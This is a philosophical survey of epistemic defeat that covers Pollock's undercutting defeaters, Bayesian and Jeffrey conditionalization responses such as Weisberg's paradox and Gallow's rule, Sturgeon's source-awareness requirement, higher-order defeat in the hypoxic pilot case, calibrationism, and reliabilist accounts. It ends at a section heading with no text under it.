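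Suppose the two fleets were once the same size, and the blue company then sold most of its cabs. The predictive accuracy of "it was blue" would fall from 80% to 41% without any change in the witness's eyesight. By Pollock's rule, the news about the fleets looks like a reliability defeater. "In a city where 15% of the cabs are blue" describes a type of circumstance, and accuracy in that circumstance is far below normal. The news would undercut the inference completely, because 0.41 is less than 0.5.

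The Bayesian instead classifies the news that the blue company had shrunk as a rebutting defeater, because it would make even someone who had never heard of the witness less confident that the cab was blue. The witness's report is still as good as before, since she is four times as likely to say "blue" when the cab is blue as when it is green. It raises the probability of blue from 0.15 to 0.41. A juror who ignored the report would be left with 0.15, which is clearly too low.

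The Bayesian classification seems better. A juror deciding whether to pay for a second eye test needs to know whether the problem is the witness's eyesight or the relative sizes of the cab fleets, and she can't learn that from predictive accuracy alone. Pollock could reply that he is interested in how far we can trust the inference from the report to the cab's colour, and that a shortage of blue cabs makes this inference less trustworthy whatever the reason. That is true, but "reliability defeater" would then cover some evidence that bears directly on the cab's colour, and undercutting defeaters were not supposed to bear on it directly.

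People also dispute whether 15% is the right starting figure. The cab in the accident was on the road at night, in a particular district, and its driver fled. If only 5% of the cabs out at night are blue, the probability that the cab was blue falls to 0.17. If blue cabs have half of all accidents because their drivers are careless, it rises to 0.8. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that people who answer 80% may not be mistaken, because the make-up of the city's fleets need not bear on this particular cab. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the fleets are equal in size but green cabs have 85% of the accidents, and people gave that figure much more weight.

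This is the reference-class problem again, and the formula can't solve it because it takes p as an input. But Cohen seems too generous to the common answer. A juror who ignores the fleets and answers 80% is in effect assuming that blue and green were equally likely, and she has even less evidence for that than for the fleet figure. If the fleet figure is all she has, she should use it, and revise it when she learns something about the night shift or the drivers.

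The 80% figure also needs care, because a witness's error rates can depend on what she expects to see, as the psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983. On the street, where she knows that most cabs are green, she may say "blue" only when the cab looks very blue. If she then calls 42% of blue cabs and 3% of green cabs blue, her report makes it 71% probable that the cab was blue. So an instrument's accuracy can depend on how common the thing it detects is, particularly when the instrument is a person.

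### Weisberg's objection

In the account so far, the perceiver becomes certain of a proposition about how something looks to her. Pollock thought people seldom form such beliefs. Richard Jeffrey, who worked on the foundations of probability, doubted that there is always a suitable proposition to be certain of. In his example, someone inspects a cloth by candlelight and decides it is probably green, possibly blue and just conceivably violet. Her credences have changed, but it is hard to name anything she has become certain of.

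Jeffrey therefore proposed a more general rule. The experience directly gives new credences to a partition, which is a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true, such as "the cloth is green", "it is blue" and "it is violet". All her other credences follow from these:

new credence in A = the sum, over the alternatives B, of (old credence in A given B) × (new credence in B)

Ordinary conditionalization is the special case of Jeffrey conditionalization in which one alternative gets a credence of 1. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, argues that neither rule can handle undercutting defeat of what a person learns directly from experience.

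Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (2014), supplies a convenient example with numbers. Sabeen is about to see a cube, which she knows is either red or green, and she gives each colour a credence of 0.5. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 10% confident that it is a trick light, which can make a cube look either colour whatever its real one. A coin toss settled the colour and a die roll settled the lighting, so neither tells her anything about the other. The cube looks red, and her credence that it is red rises to 0.95. Then she looks up and sees the trick light. Her credence should return to 0.5, but it can't if she applied Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "not red". The proof is short:

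1. Before she looks, colour and lighting are independent. Her credence in the trick light is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 given that the cube is red and 0.1 given that it isn't.
2. The look directly changes only her credences in "red" and "not red". Jeffrey's rule keeps every credence *given* red, or *given* not red, as it was. Philosophers call this feature rigidity.
3. So her credence in the trick light is still 0.1 given red and 0.1 given not red, and therefore 0.1 overall, however confident she has become that the cube is red.
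4. Colour and lighting are therefore still independent, and independence runs both ways. Her credence in red given the trick light equals her credence in red, which is now 0.95.
5. When she sees the trick light and conditionalizes on it, her credence in red stays at 0.95.

Before she looked, the lighting had no bearing on her opinion about the colour, but afterwards it should matter a great deal. No rigid rule can create such a connection between the alternatives it starts from and anything else.

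### What the replies cost

Weisberg's critics accept the proof but question whether Jeffrey's rule applied to that partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that it didn't, because rigidity clearly fails there. Once the cube has looked red, Sabeen should think a trick light is almost certain if the cube is really green, and unlikely if it is red. Her credence in a trick light given each colour should therefore change, so she needs a different partition. With an appropriate one, the later defeater has its proper effect. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also answers the objection by choosing a partition that captures the direct impact of the evidence.

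This reply makes Jeffrey's rule harder to use. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a blog post from 2013, observes that the partition would have to cover the lighting, the state of the perceiver's eyes, whether she is dreaming and so on. One of the main attractions of Jeffrey's rule was that people no longer had to find a detailed "observation sentence" to be certain of, but a partition this fine is hardly easier to find. The post also raises the question of what settles the new credences. Suppose a glimpse of a tablecloth in dim light raises someone's credence that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, and a moment later she has an identical glimpse. The second glimpse should barely change her credence, but a credence of 0.4 does not record that she has already had the first.

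McGrew, in *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014), takes up Weisberg's example of a jelly bean in a room with red-tinted light, and recommends using Jeffrey's rule more modestly, to update particular propositions one at a time. For each of these, the rule requires much less rigidity than Weisberg assumes. Sabeen might use it to work out how likely the cube is to match a red box, but not to revise her opinion about the lights. The drawback is that the rule no longer turns one complete set of credences into the next. McGrew also concedes that two of Weisberg's other problems, about the order in which evidence arrives and the source of the rule's inputs, become more pressing.

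Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that the objection's assumptions hold only if the look changed nothing except Sabeen's credences in "red" and "not red". In that case she has no new opinion about why they changed. For all she believes, she became more confident through testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so she has no reason to think the lighting matters. We know that she was looking at the cube, but the model leaves this out of her beliefs. If she has even the slightest hunch that her eyesight was responsible, the partition must contain more than "red" and "not red", and the paradox disappears.

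This explains well why the proof gives such an odd result, and it protects the rule from contradiction. But nearly everyone who sees a red cube knows that she is seeing it. Huber accepts that the paradox may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies, and this limit excludes the simple use that made the rule attractive as an account of perception.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, shows how to supply what is missing. The partition should contain combinations of colour and defeater, such as "red cube, normal light" and "red cube, trick light", and the experience should set a credence for each. Rigidity is then harmless, because the experience has already connected colour with lighting before Jeffrey's rule is applied. Miller argues that the rule always required this kind of extra input. For example, if a ball looks red and round, and the experience sets the credence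 in "red" to 0.7 and in "round" to 0.9, those two credences don't determine the credence in "red and round", which could lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7.

The rule now explains less, because Sabeen's background knowledge about lights affects her credences before the rule applies. Weisberg objected, in a later passage that Miller quotes, that this is "precisely the kind of work our update rule was supposed to do". Miller agrees that the Bayesian loses some explanatory power, but replies that the rule still governs the great majority of Sabeen's credences. That is a reasonable defence of Jeffrey's rule in general, but it doesn't help someone who wanted the rule to explain undercutting defeat, since the rule leaves that to whatever produces the inputs.

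Gallow tries to recover some of the explanation with a new rule. If the lighting is normal, Sabeen's evidence from the look is that the cube is red, and if it is a trick light, the look gives her no evidence about the colour. She should therefore conditionalize separately within each possibility and leave her credences in the two possibilities unchanged. Her credence in red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and it falls to 0.5 when she sees the trick light.

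The table shows why we can't model her update as simply learning the sentence "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" and conditionalizing on it.

| Method | Normal, red | Normal, green | Trick, red | Trick, green | Red overall | Red after she sees the trick light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jeffrey's rule on colour alone | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
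| Learning the "if" sentence | 0.82 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Learning the "if" sentence gets the final step right, but it raises her credence in the trick light from 0.10 to 0.18 for no good reason. The same thing would happen if the cube looked green. A bookmaker could therefore charge her $99 for a ticket that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, and be sure of buying it back for $90 once she had looked.

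In its first form, Gallow's rule never lets a look change her opinion about the lighting, even if the trick light is twice as likely to make things look red as not. Gallow fixes this by adding a factor that weights each hypothesis about the lighting by how well it predicted the evidence common to all the hypotheses, such as that the cube looks red. The rule's results can also depend on the order in which evidence arrives, so he has her go back to her initial credences each time and apply all her evidence together.

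Miller's *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019) argues that both versions are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, and lists several further problems. One is that every possible defeater has to appear in the background hypotheses, and n possible defeaters require at least 2ⁿ hypotheses, or more than a million for 20 defeaters. Another is that anyone who became certain that the lighting was normal and nothing else was wrong would have to be certain of the colour too. But a person in Jeffrey's candlelight could know all about the lighting and her eyes and still be unsure whether the cloth was green.

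Miller also argues that the revised rule favours one side in an old dispute about scepticism. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the light is normal and 50% confident that it is red, and thinks there is a 20% chance that a hat is red. Some philosophers, following G. E. Moore, hold that seeing a red-looking hat could make her 90% confident that it is red. Under Gallow's rule, she would first have to become 87.5% confident that the light was normal. But a red look is more likely under red light than under normal light, so it should make her less confident that the light is normal. Followers of Moore will count this against the rule, while anyone who doubts that a look can remove suspicions about the light that may have caused it will think the rule gets the case right.

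A simpler way out is to go back to the instrument model. If Sabeen conditionalizes on "the cube looks red to me", and the trick light is equally likely to make it look red or green, she ends up with the same credences as under Gallow's rule. Gallow replies that this only moves the problem. She might learn that a neuroscientist has given her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. That news would not lower her credence in "it looks red to me", just as news of the trick light did not lower her credence in "it is red".

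The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that every belief from experience is open to undercutting. It has less force in the usual cases of reliability defeaters, such as bad light, tinted glasses and poor eyesight, because none of these casts doubt on how things look. In those cases the instrument model requires only that the perceiver can tell how things look to her and had suitable credences about looks beforehand. According to Miller, Weisberg regards the puzzle as a reason to prefer a less subjective kind of Bayesianism, in which people update directly on perceptual states. That would be closer to Pollock's view, in which the agent also reasons from the percept itself.

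### A prior to fall back on

The Bayesian and Pollock's agent often agree when they have the same statistics, but differ more when information is missing. If Pollock's agent is told that only 41% of the witness's reports of blue are right, it can use the statistical syllogism to conclude, with a strength of 0.18, that the cab was not blue. This strength corresponds to the Bayesian's probability of 0.59. Pollock's agent can also conclude that the wall is not red if accuracy is 0.3.

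When a defeater removes all the support that the ball's appearance gave, the Bayesian returns to her earlier credence that it is red, while Pollock's agent falls back on any other reasons it has, such as the label on the box. The label also raised the Bayesian's starting credence, so the difference is small. But if the agent knows nothing else about the ball, it draws no conclusion, while the Bayesian still has a credence. She returns to 0.5 if she started by treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely, or to 0.1 if she started by treating ten colours as equally likely. Pollock's agent seems more honest about its ignorance, but drawing no conclusion doesn't help much in deciding how much to bet.

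The Bayesian account handles uncertainty about whether there is a defeater better than Pollock's does. A 40% chance that her eyes are faulty lowers the woman's credence from 0.9 to 0.74. For Pollock's agent, a 40% chance of a fault is not a reason to believe that there is one, so the percept seems to keep its full strength. The agent can get the Bayesian result only by taking the circumstance to be that the optician has given this warning, and using the accuracy in that circumstance, 0.74, which gives a strength of 0.48.

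The Bayesian also avoids the fault in DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION, which treats an upper limit on accuracy as the true figure. A Bayesian who knows only that her accuracy is at most 0.8 has to spread her credence over the possible accuracies. If her credence that the thing is red starts at 0.5 and she spreads her credence about her accuracy evenly from 0.5 to 0.8, a red look raises the first credence to 0.65. If she spreads it evenly from 0 to 0.8 instead, a red look lowers the first credence to 0.4. Her ignorance no longer counts in favour of the percept, but the result depends heavily on which spread she chooses.

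The Bayesian also doesn't have to pick out one type of circumstance and ask whether it is projectible, because she conditionalizes on everything she has learned. The man born in the first second of the twentieth century causes her no trouble if she knows that he isn't wearing rose-coloured glasses. But she needs a credence that a thing is red given that it looks red in this light, through these glasses, at this distance, and another for every other combination she might meet. The laws of probability don't supply these credences. As Miller points out, they also don't rule out the odd properties that Goodman warned about, so the Bayesian must exclude those through her choice of starting credences. She has no more of a general theory of how to do that than Pollock had of projectibility.

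## Accounts on which the believer must have a view about the source

For Pollock and the Bayesian, the storekeeper's remark about the lamps matters because it bears on the connection between how the ball looks and what colour it is. But Scott Sturgeon thinks the remark defeats the visitor's belief only because she also takes that belief to come from looking at the ball.

His target is the general definition of an undercutting defeater that Pollock gave in a 1999 book with Joseph Cruz, which McGrath quotes. On this definition, a state undercuts a percept as a reason for a belief if it defeats that reason and gives the person a reason to doubt that she would have the percept only if its content were true. When the reason is itself a belief, the doubt is about whether that belief would be true only if the conclusion were true. The news about the lamps fits this definition because the visitor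 now doubts that the ball would look red to her only if it were red. Pollock's numerical rule is a special case in which the doubt comes from a statistic.

### The milk taster

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, describes a woman who sips some milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she judges milk more by smell than by taste, but she thinks smell plays no part. She concludes that the milk is fine. Then someone she trusts tells her that her nose is blocked and she is randomly hallucinating smells. She now doubts that she would have had that whole experience, smell included, only if the milk were fine. But she sees no reason to change her mind about the milk, and Sturgeon thinks she is right not to.

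McGrath objects that the taster in this example could reason that, because her sense of taste is sound, she would still have had the combined experience only if the milk were fine. McGrath therefore changes the example so that she relies on smell alone but thinks she relies on taste alone. In a similar case from Sturgeon, a worker sorts two varieties of a product on a conveyor belt by smell, believes she sorts them by sight, and hears that her sense of smell is unreliable.

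Technically, these cases don't refute Pollock and Cruz's definition, because it requires that the news actually defeat the reason, and the news hasn't done so if the taster is still justified. But then her doubt about the connection can't explain defeat, since she has that doubt and her justification is unaffected.

Sturgeon proposes that believing a source to be untrustworthy undercuts a person's belief exactly when she also thinks the belief comes from that source, whether or not it really does. If someone told the taster that her sense of *taste* was faulty, she would lose her justification because she thinks her belief comes from taste, even though it comes from her nose, which is working. Rebutting defeaters don't require the believer to have a view about the source. A lab report that the milk is sour counts against her belief whatever she thinks the belief rests on.

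Sturgeon uses an unpublished example by Dorothy Edgington to show that people routinely keep track of where their beliefs come from. A burglar plans to look for an alarm and to break in only if there isn't one. Before he looks, he might give himself a 5% chance of breaking in if the house has an alarm and a 90% chance if it doesn't. He then looks and seems to see an alarm. Both figures should now be about 5%, because he will stay away even if the alarm he saw is a dummy. David Lewis pointed out in an unpublished reply that once the burglar has finished looking, the alarm no longer affects whether he breaks in.

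The burglar needs to lose a connection between the alarm and the break-in, whereas Sabeen needed to gain one between her cube's colour and the lighting. Jeffrey's rule, applied only to "alarm" and "no alarm", would leave his 5% and 90% as they were, so it gets both cases wrong. The burglar example makes it plausible that people usually register that they have learned something by looking, but it doesn't show that undercutting depends on their doing so. Sturgeon needs the milk taster example to show that.

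### Replies to Sturgeon

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, denies that rebutting and undercutting defeat work differently. Suppose one source supports "the milk is fine" and another supports "the milk is sour" equally strongly. If the second can defeat the first only when the taster believes that they are equally strong, then rebutting defeat also requires beliefs about one's own reasons. If the second can defeat the first without that belief, Casullo sees no reason to require such beliefs for undercutting.

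McGrath agrees that rebutting defeat needs no such belief. Otherwise a single source could presumably support nothing until the believer had a view about its strength. But this doesn't resolve the case of the milk taster, which was Sturgeon's reason for treating the two kinds of defeat differently. Anyone who wants to defend Pollock has to either say that she has lost her justification or explain why she hasn't. Casullo's other point is easier to accept. It is that defeat should depend on whether a person has justification for a view about her source, regardless of the view she holds. The visitor, for example, can't protect her belief about the ball by stubbornly insisting that she never used her eyes.

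Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, keeps Sturgeon's idea but requires less of the believer. In his example, Adam says that Paul McCartney was the drummer of the Beatles, and a listener comes to believe that McCartney played in the band. Lauren then says that Adam knows little about pop music. Her remark would not undermine the listener's belief if he thought it came from someone else. But he needs only what Melis calls a higher-order commitment about the source, something he would accept on reflection if he had to defend his belief, even if he has never thought about where it came from. Melis also separates faults in a source from faults in a particular process. A logician who finds a mistake in a student's proof discredits that proof, but the student may be generally good at proofs.

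Melis's verdict on people like the taster depends on whether a person can be justified without being aware of what justifies her. On reflection, the taster would accept that her belief rests on taste, but an idealised version of her, with no mistaken ideas about how she formed the belief, would accept that it rests on smell. If awareness is unnecessary, news about her nose defeats the justification she actually has. If awareness is necessary, she never had any justification from smell for the news to defeat.

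The idealised taster seems to make the requirement almost empty, because she accepts that the belief rests on smell whenever it does. So for the taster's actual justification, the condition requires only that the news concern the source the taster is really using, and Pollock could agree to that.

McGrath thinks Pollock is right about inference. A pollster asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, 87% say Republican, and she infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins. According to McGrath, she loses her justification even if she has never thought about what her belief rests on, or wrongly thinks it rests on something else. People can make inferences well or badly, and they make one badly if they have reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion.

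McGrath argues that this explanation fails for beliefs that come straight from experience. If the taster doubts that this smell indicates good milk, she shouldn't infer from the belief "I am smelling this" that the milk is fine. But she goes directly from the smell to the belief about the milk, without that inference. To conclude that her belief has an unreliable basis, she would need the further premise that it rests on smell. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat and counts it as a third kind, alongside rebutting and undercutting.

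On this proposal, if the visitor to the storeroom simply sees that the ball is red, without inferring it, the news about the lamps can affect her only through a thought about her own mind. McGrath finds this hard to believe. Someone who won't call something an eggplant because there are fake ones around would naturally explain that it could easily be a fake, without mentioning her beliefs or what they are based on. When someone learns that she is hallucinating, though, a thought about herself does seem appropriate.

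McGrath therefore suggests that most perceptual beliefs are inferences. The visitor infers "the ball is red" from "the ball looks red", where looking red is a fact about the ball and not about her experience. The lamps then undercut her inference in the way Pollock described. But on this account people would have to make an inference whenever they recognise an eggplant, which may portray seeing as more intellectual than it is.

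Pollock can avoid the problem in another way, because he thought people could assess the step from a percept to a belief much like any other inference. If he was right, the taster's doubt about smell makes her step a bad one, and she loses her justification. The verdict on this case therefore depends on whether people can "reason" from a percept, so that dispute is not just about words.

Sturgeon and McGrath also seem too confident that the taster is still justified. She is blameless, since nobody could expect her to know that she judges milk by smell. But a pollster who is wrong about the basis of her own belief may be just as blameless, and McGrath doesn't excuse her. McGrath's theory of inference distinguishes the two cases, but someone who doesn't accept it could reasonably judge them alike.

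### Children and chimpanzees

If undercutting always requires a view about the source of one's belief, it can't affect a creature that has no concept of belief. Melis accepts this and says that unreflective agents can suffer rebutting defeat but not undermining defeat. His idealised agent doesn't obviously change the result, because correcting a child's mistakes about her beliefs is different from giving her the concept of belief.

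In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann shows how hard it would be for such a child to learn about undercutters. Children start attributing beliefs to people at around three. Suppose a younger child has learned to use a thermometer that shows either "okay" or "too hot to touch", and a parent tells her to ignore it when a red light is on. The parent means that she should stop forming beliefs from the reading. But the child might take the light to mean that the reading is false, and decide that a pan marked "too hot" is safe to touch. Hofmann grants that a child without the concept of belief could in principle have the right habit, and doubts only that she could ordinarily acquire it. He concludes that small children can respond rationally to reasons for belief before they can respond to undercutters.

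Chimpanzees seem to revise their beliefs when new evidence undercuts what they saw or heard. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees looked for food in one of two places. In one version, they chose a place after seeing food there through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In the other, they chose a place after hearing a rattling sound, and the experimenter then revealed a stone. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes revealed a fully transparent screen in the first version and a leaf in the second. The chimpanzees switched to the other place significantly more often after the picture or the stone, and the effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound.

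The chimpanzees might have treated the stone as plain evidence that there was no food there, as Hofmann's child might treat the red light. The leaf makes this less likely, because it wasn't the hidden food either, but a leaf doesn't rattle. So they seem to have noticed that the stone accounted for the noise, which is the kind of information an undercutter provides.

It is harder to say whether the chimpanzees had views about the source of their beliefs. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, conclude from the way chimpanzees handle conflicting evidence that they evaluate it metacognitively, by representing and weighing it as evidence. If so, Sturgeon can say that the animals have the views he requires. But a chimpanzee that thought only "the stone made that noise" would have had enough reason to switch. That thought, like the thought that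 the eggplant could easily be a fake, is about an object and not about the thinker's own beliefs. The experiment is therefore some evidence against the claim that all undercutting requires a view about one's own beliefs, though it doesn't rule that claim out.

### A pilot short of oxygen

A person can also get evidence that her reasoning, rather than her perception, is unreliable. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* adapts an example by Adam Elga. A cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Her credence that she has is 0.5. She knows that the dial readings strongly support either "enough" or "not enough". She reads the dials, works out the answer, and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then warns her that she has probably been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen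 that impairs reasoning while everything feels normal. Pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance at such problems. In fact she is well and has reasoned correctly, but she has every reason to trust the warning.

Many philosophers think her credence should go back to about 0.5. Schoenfield lists David Christensen, Sophie Horowitz, Paulina Sliwa, Katia Vavova, John Pittard, Darren Bradley and Elga among them. Roger White, Thomas Kelly, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Michael Titelbaum, Amia Srinivasan and Brian Weatherson have argued against such verdicts.

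Unlike news about red lamps, the warning doesn't make the conclusion less probable given the readings. This is clearest when the readings leave no room for doubt. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, describes a pilot, Andy, whose tank holds enough fuel for 20,000 miles and is three quarters full. She has flown 5,000 of the 16,000 miles to Hawaii, so she has fuel for 15,000 miles and needs enough for 11,000. Adding "Andy has hypoxia" to these facts doesn't make it any less certain that she will get there. In the storeroom, by contrast, adding "the lamps are red" to "the ball looks red" makes it less probable that the ball is red.

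Pollock's account has no obvious place for Andy's warning. His reliability defeaters attack defeasible reasons, and her calculation is a deduction.

Evidence about how well a person has formed a belief is called higher-order evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye contrasts it with ordinary undercutting, using the example of a detective who thinks fingerprints and witnesses point to Jack. If she learns that someone planted the fingerprints and that the witnesses have poor eyesight, she should stop thinking that Jack's guilt best explains the evidence. But if she learns that a drug has made her judge murder cases at random, she has learned nothing about what best explains the fingerprints.

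Another mark of higher-order defeat, according to DiPaolo, is that it gives a person reason to reconsider whichever conclusion she reached. The hypoxia warning gives Andy reason to reconsider her conclusion, whether it was that she had enough fuel or that she didn't. News of red lamps gives a person reason to reconsider if she thought the wall was red, but not if she thought it wasn't. The two cases do differ, but the difference doesn't separate reasoning from perception, because someone who learns that her colour vision is no better than chance should also reconsider whatever colour she thought she saw.

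### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationism generalizes the verdict about the pilot. It holds that a person's confidence in her conclusion should match how reliable she should expect her judgement to be. If pilots in her condition get such problems right 80% of the time, and she started at 50% confidence, she should be 80% confident. If they do no better than chance, she should return to 50%.

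The rule conflicts with the idea that people should believe what their total evidence supports. Andy's evidence, including the warning, still supports "enough fuel". Yet it seems incoherent for her to believe this firmly while thinking that the way she reached it was about as reliable as a coin toss. Christensen accepts that both demands are ideals of rationality and that a person in Andy's position must violate one of them. DiPaolo replies that two ideals can conflict without making anyone irrational, just as someone who lies to prevent harm need not be morally at fault. He suggests that the warning gives Andy a reason not to be in that state of belief, and that she can weigh this reason against her evidence about the fuel.

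Opponents of calibrationism object that it ignores the original evidence. Suppose two pilots have the same readings, which in fact show that there is enough fuel. One concludes that there is enough, the other mistakenly concludes that there isn't, and both know that pilots in their condition are right 80% of the time. Under calibrationism, the first should be 80% confident that there is enough fuel and the second 80% confident that there isn't. Neither recommendation depends on what the readings support, although both pilots still have them. Kelly holds, about disagreements between equally able people, that the one who handled the evidence correctly needs to lower her confidence only a little, and the same could apply here. A calibrationist could instead assign 80% confidence to whatever the readings really support, but the pilot who made the mistake can't tell that they support there being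 enough fuel.

Another objection concerns expected accuracy. Before take-off, the pilot can ask which plan for using the readings would bring her credences closest to the truth. Suppose the readings make it 90% probable that she has enough fuel. Hypoxia won't change the relation between the readings and the fuel, so she does best by planning to have a credence of 0.9 whether or not she gets a warning. One way to score accuracy is to square the difference between her credence and the truth value (1 if she has enough fuel, 0 if she doesn't), so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

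But a hypoxic pilot may fail to carry out the plan "have a credence of 0.9". If she tries, and misreads the evidence half the time, she will end up at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. Her expected score is then 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by going to 0.5. Schoenfield has elsewhere distinguished the best procedure to follow from the best procedure to plan to follow, and a distinction of this sort considerably weakens the objection. It is still odd that, by the pilot's own earlier judgment, she would be more accurate if she responded to the readings alone than to the readings and the warning together.

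### Why a judgement is not quite a reading

The instrument model seems to offer calibrationists a way to avoid such oddities. The woman with faulty colour vision conditionalized on "the wall looks red to me", so perhaps the pilot should conditionalize on "I judged that the readings support 'enough'". Schoenfield argued in 2025 that this can't work if the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe. The argument depends on the principle that, roughly, the pilot's credence that she has enough fuel should be the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how probable she thinks it is that each is the rational one.

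1. After the warning, her credence that she has enough fuel should be 0.5. By the linking principle, her credence that the readings support "enough" should then be 0.5 as well.
2. On the instrument model, a warning that a reading is no better than chance returns a person to the credence she had before the reading. So her credence that the readings support "enough" must have been 0.5 from the start.
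3. Suppose the rational credence that she has enough fuel is 0.9 if the readings support "enough" and 0.1 if they support "not enough". With even odds between the two, the linking principle gives her a credence of 0.5 on the readings alone.
4. But the example says that the readings alone make a high credence rational.

The instrumentalist could give up the last claim and say that the readings support "enough" only when combined with the pilot's judgement. But a pilot who understood this would be confident that the readings alone support neither answer. She could then hardly judge that they support "enough", so she would have no judgement to treat as a reading. This problem arises because "rational" has to describe both what the instrument measures and how the pilot should use the instrument. It doesn't arise for the wall, because the wall's colour doesn't depend on what anyone should believe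 about it.

Schoenfield herself suggests giving the pilot two sorts of credence. Her instantaneous credence is the one she would express if someone asked her before the flight what such readings would show and gave her five seconds to answer. She would say that she had no idea. Her reflective credence is the one she would reach by thinking the matter through. On the plane, she defers to her reflective credence as she would to an expert's, and she stops doing so when the warning arrives. On this account, she is uncertain about what she would conclude and how far to trust it, rather than about rationality itself.

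This model describes well what an ordinary pilot does. The pilot's instantaneous credence is much like that of a ground controller who hears the pilot's conclusion but can't see the dials, and nobody doubts that the controller should discount a hypoxic pilot's word. However, the model no longer describes an ideal reasoner, who would see at once what the readings show. Many defenders of lowering confidence, including Christensen, wanted their verdict to hold for ideal reasoners too.

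### Disputes about cases and disputes about a word

Several of these disagreements are about who is justified in a particular case. Sturgeon and McGrath think the milk taster keeps her justification when she hears about her nose. Pollock's account implies that she loses it, and Melis's implies that she loses the justification she actually has. McGrath thinks a pollster with a mistaken view of her own basis loses her justification on hearing about the coins, but Sturgeon's condition implies that she keeps it. The dispute over whether the pilot should lower her confidence is also about a particular case.

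Philosophers disagree even about the case of the red lamps. Comesaña, in *Empirical Justification and Defeasibility*, holds that an experience of a red wall gives a person the reason *that the wall is red*, and that the lighting has no bearing on that reason. Comesaña therefore accepts that the person is still justified in believing that the wall is red after learning that red lights are shining on it. Sturgeon, McGrath and Pollock all assume that the person is no longer justified.

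Other disagreements are about terminology. Suppose the milk taster, who relies on smell but thinks she relies on taste, hears that her sense of taste is faulty. Sturgeon and McGrath agree that she loses her justification, but Sturgeon calls this undercutting and McGrath calls it higher-order defeat. Philosophers also use "undercutting" differently when they discuss faulty reasoning. Hofmann counts evidence that a detective was too tired to think straight as one kind of undercutter, a "basing-undercutting" defeater, because it suggests that her belief isn't properly based on her reasons. DiPaolo uses "undercutting" only for evidence like the news about the lamps. The two could still agree about what the detective should believe.

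## Reliabilist accounts, and the denial that such evidence destroys knowledge

The accounts so far explain defeat by what the visitor believes, or has reason to believe, about the lamps, her eyes or her own beliefs. Process reliabilists start instead from how well her eyes actually work. On the simplest version of their view, which Beddor (2026) gives in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in the relevant situations. Reliabilists leave "high" vague because the ordinary word "justified" is vague too.

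This definition is attractive partly because it mentions only causes, truth and falsehood, so it explains justification without using "reason", "evidence" or any other term that already contains the idea of justification. To keep this advantage, a reliabilist who adds "and the believer has no defeater" must say what a defeater is without using such terms.

### Jones and his parents

Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop the view, saw the difficulty in his 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* In his example, Jones remembers events from when he was seven. His parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories of the period. Jones has excellent reason to trust them, but he still believes what he remembers. His memories are genuine and memory is a reliable process, so the simple definition implies that these beliefs are justified. Goldman thought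 they were not. The visitor is in the same position if she ignores the storekeeper's joke about the lamps.

A reliabilist might reply that the visitor is now using a different and worse process, trusting her eyes while ignoring testimony that they mislead her. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, doubts that this reply works in general. People can ignore good evidence in endlessly many ways, and for each one the reliabilist would need a principled way to describe the process so that it counts as reliable before the evidence arrives and unreliable afterwards. Most people would simply call the visitor's process "seeing". And if she thinks the storekeeper is a fool and ignores him, his remark has no effect on her belief, so it is hard to see why a description of what causes the belief should include it.

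Goldman instead added a second condition. Even a reliably produced belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available and would have dropped the belief had she also used it. Believing one's parents is generally reliable, and if Jones had believed what his parents told him, he would have stopped trusting his memories of that year. The visitor could likewise have believed the storekeeper.

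Few beliefs would pass this test if "available" covered everything a person could do. Jonathan Kvanvig objected that one could always ask a competent person who happens to disagree. But Goldman had excluded gathering new evidence, and meant processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it. This restriction causes trouble with an example of Hilary Kornblith's, in which a headstrong young physicist gives a talk and doesn't even hear a colleague's devastating objection. Goldman later seemed to agree that the physicist's belief is unjustified, but as Beddor points out, listening to the colleague looks like gathering new evidence.

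### Counterexamples to Goldman's condition

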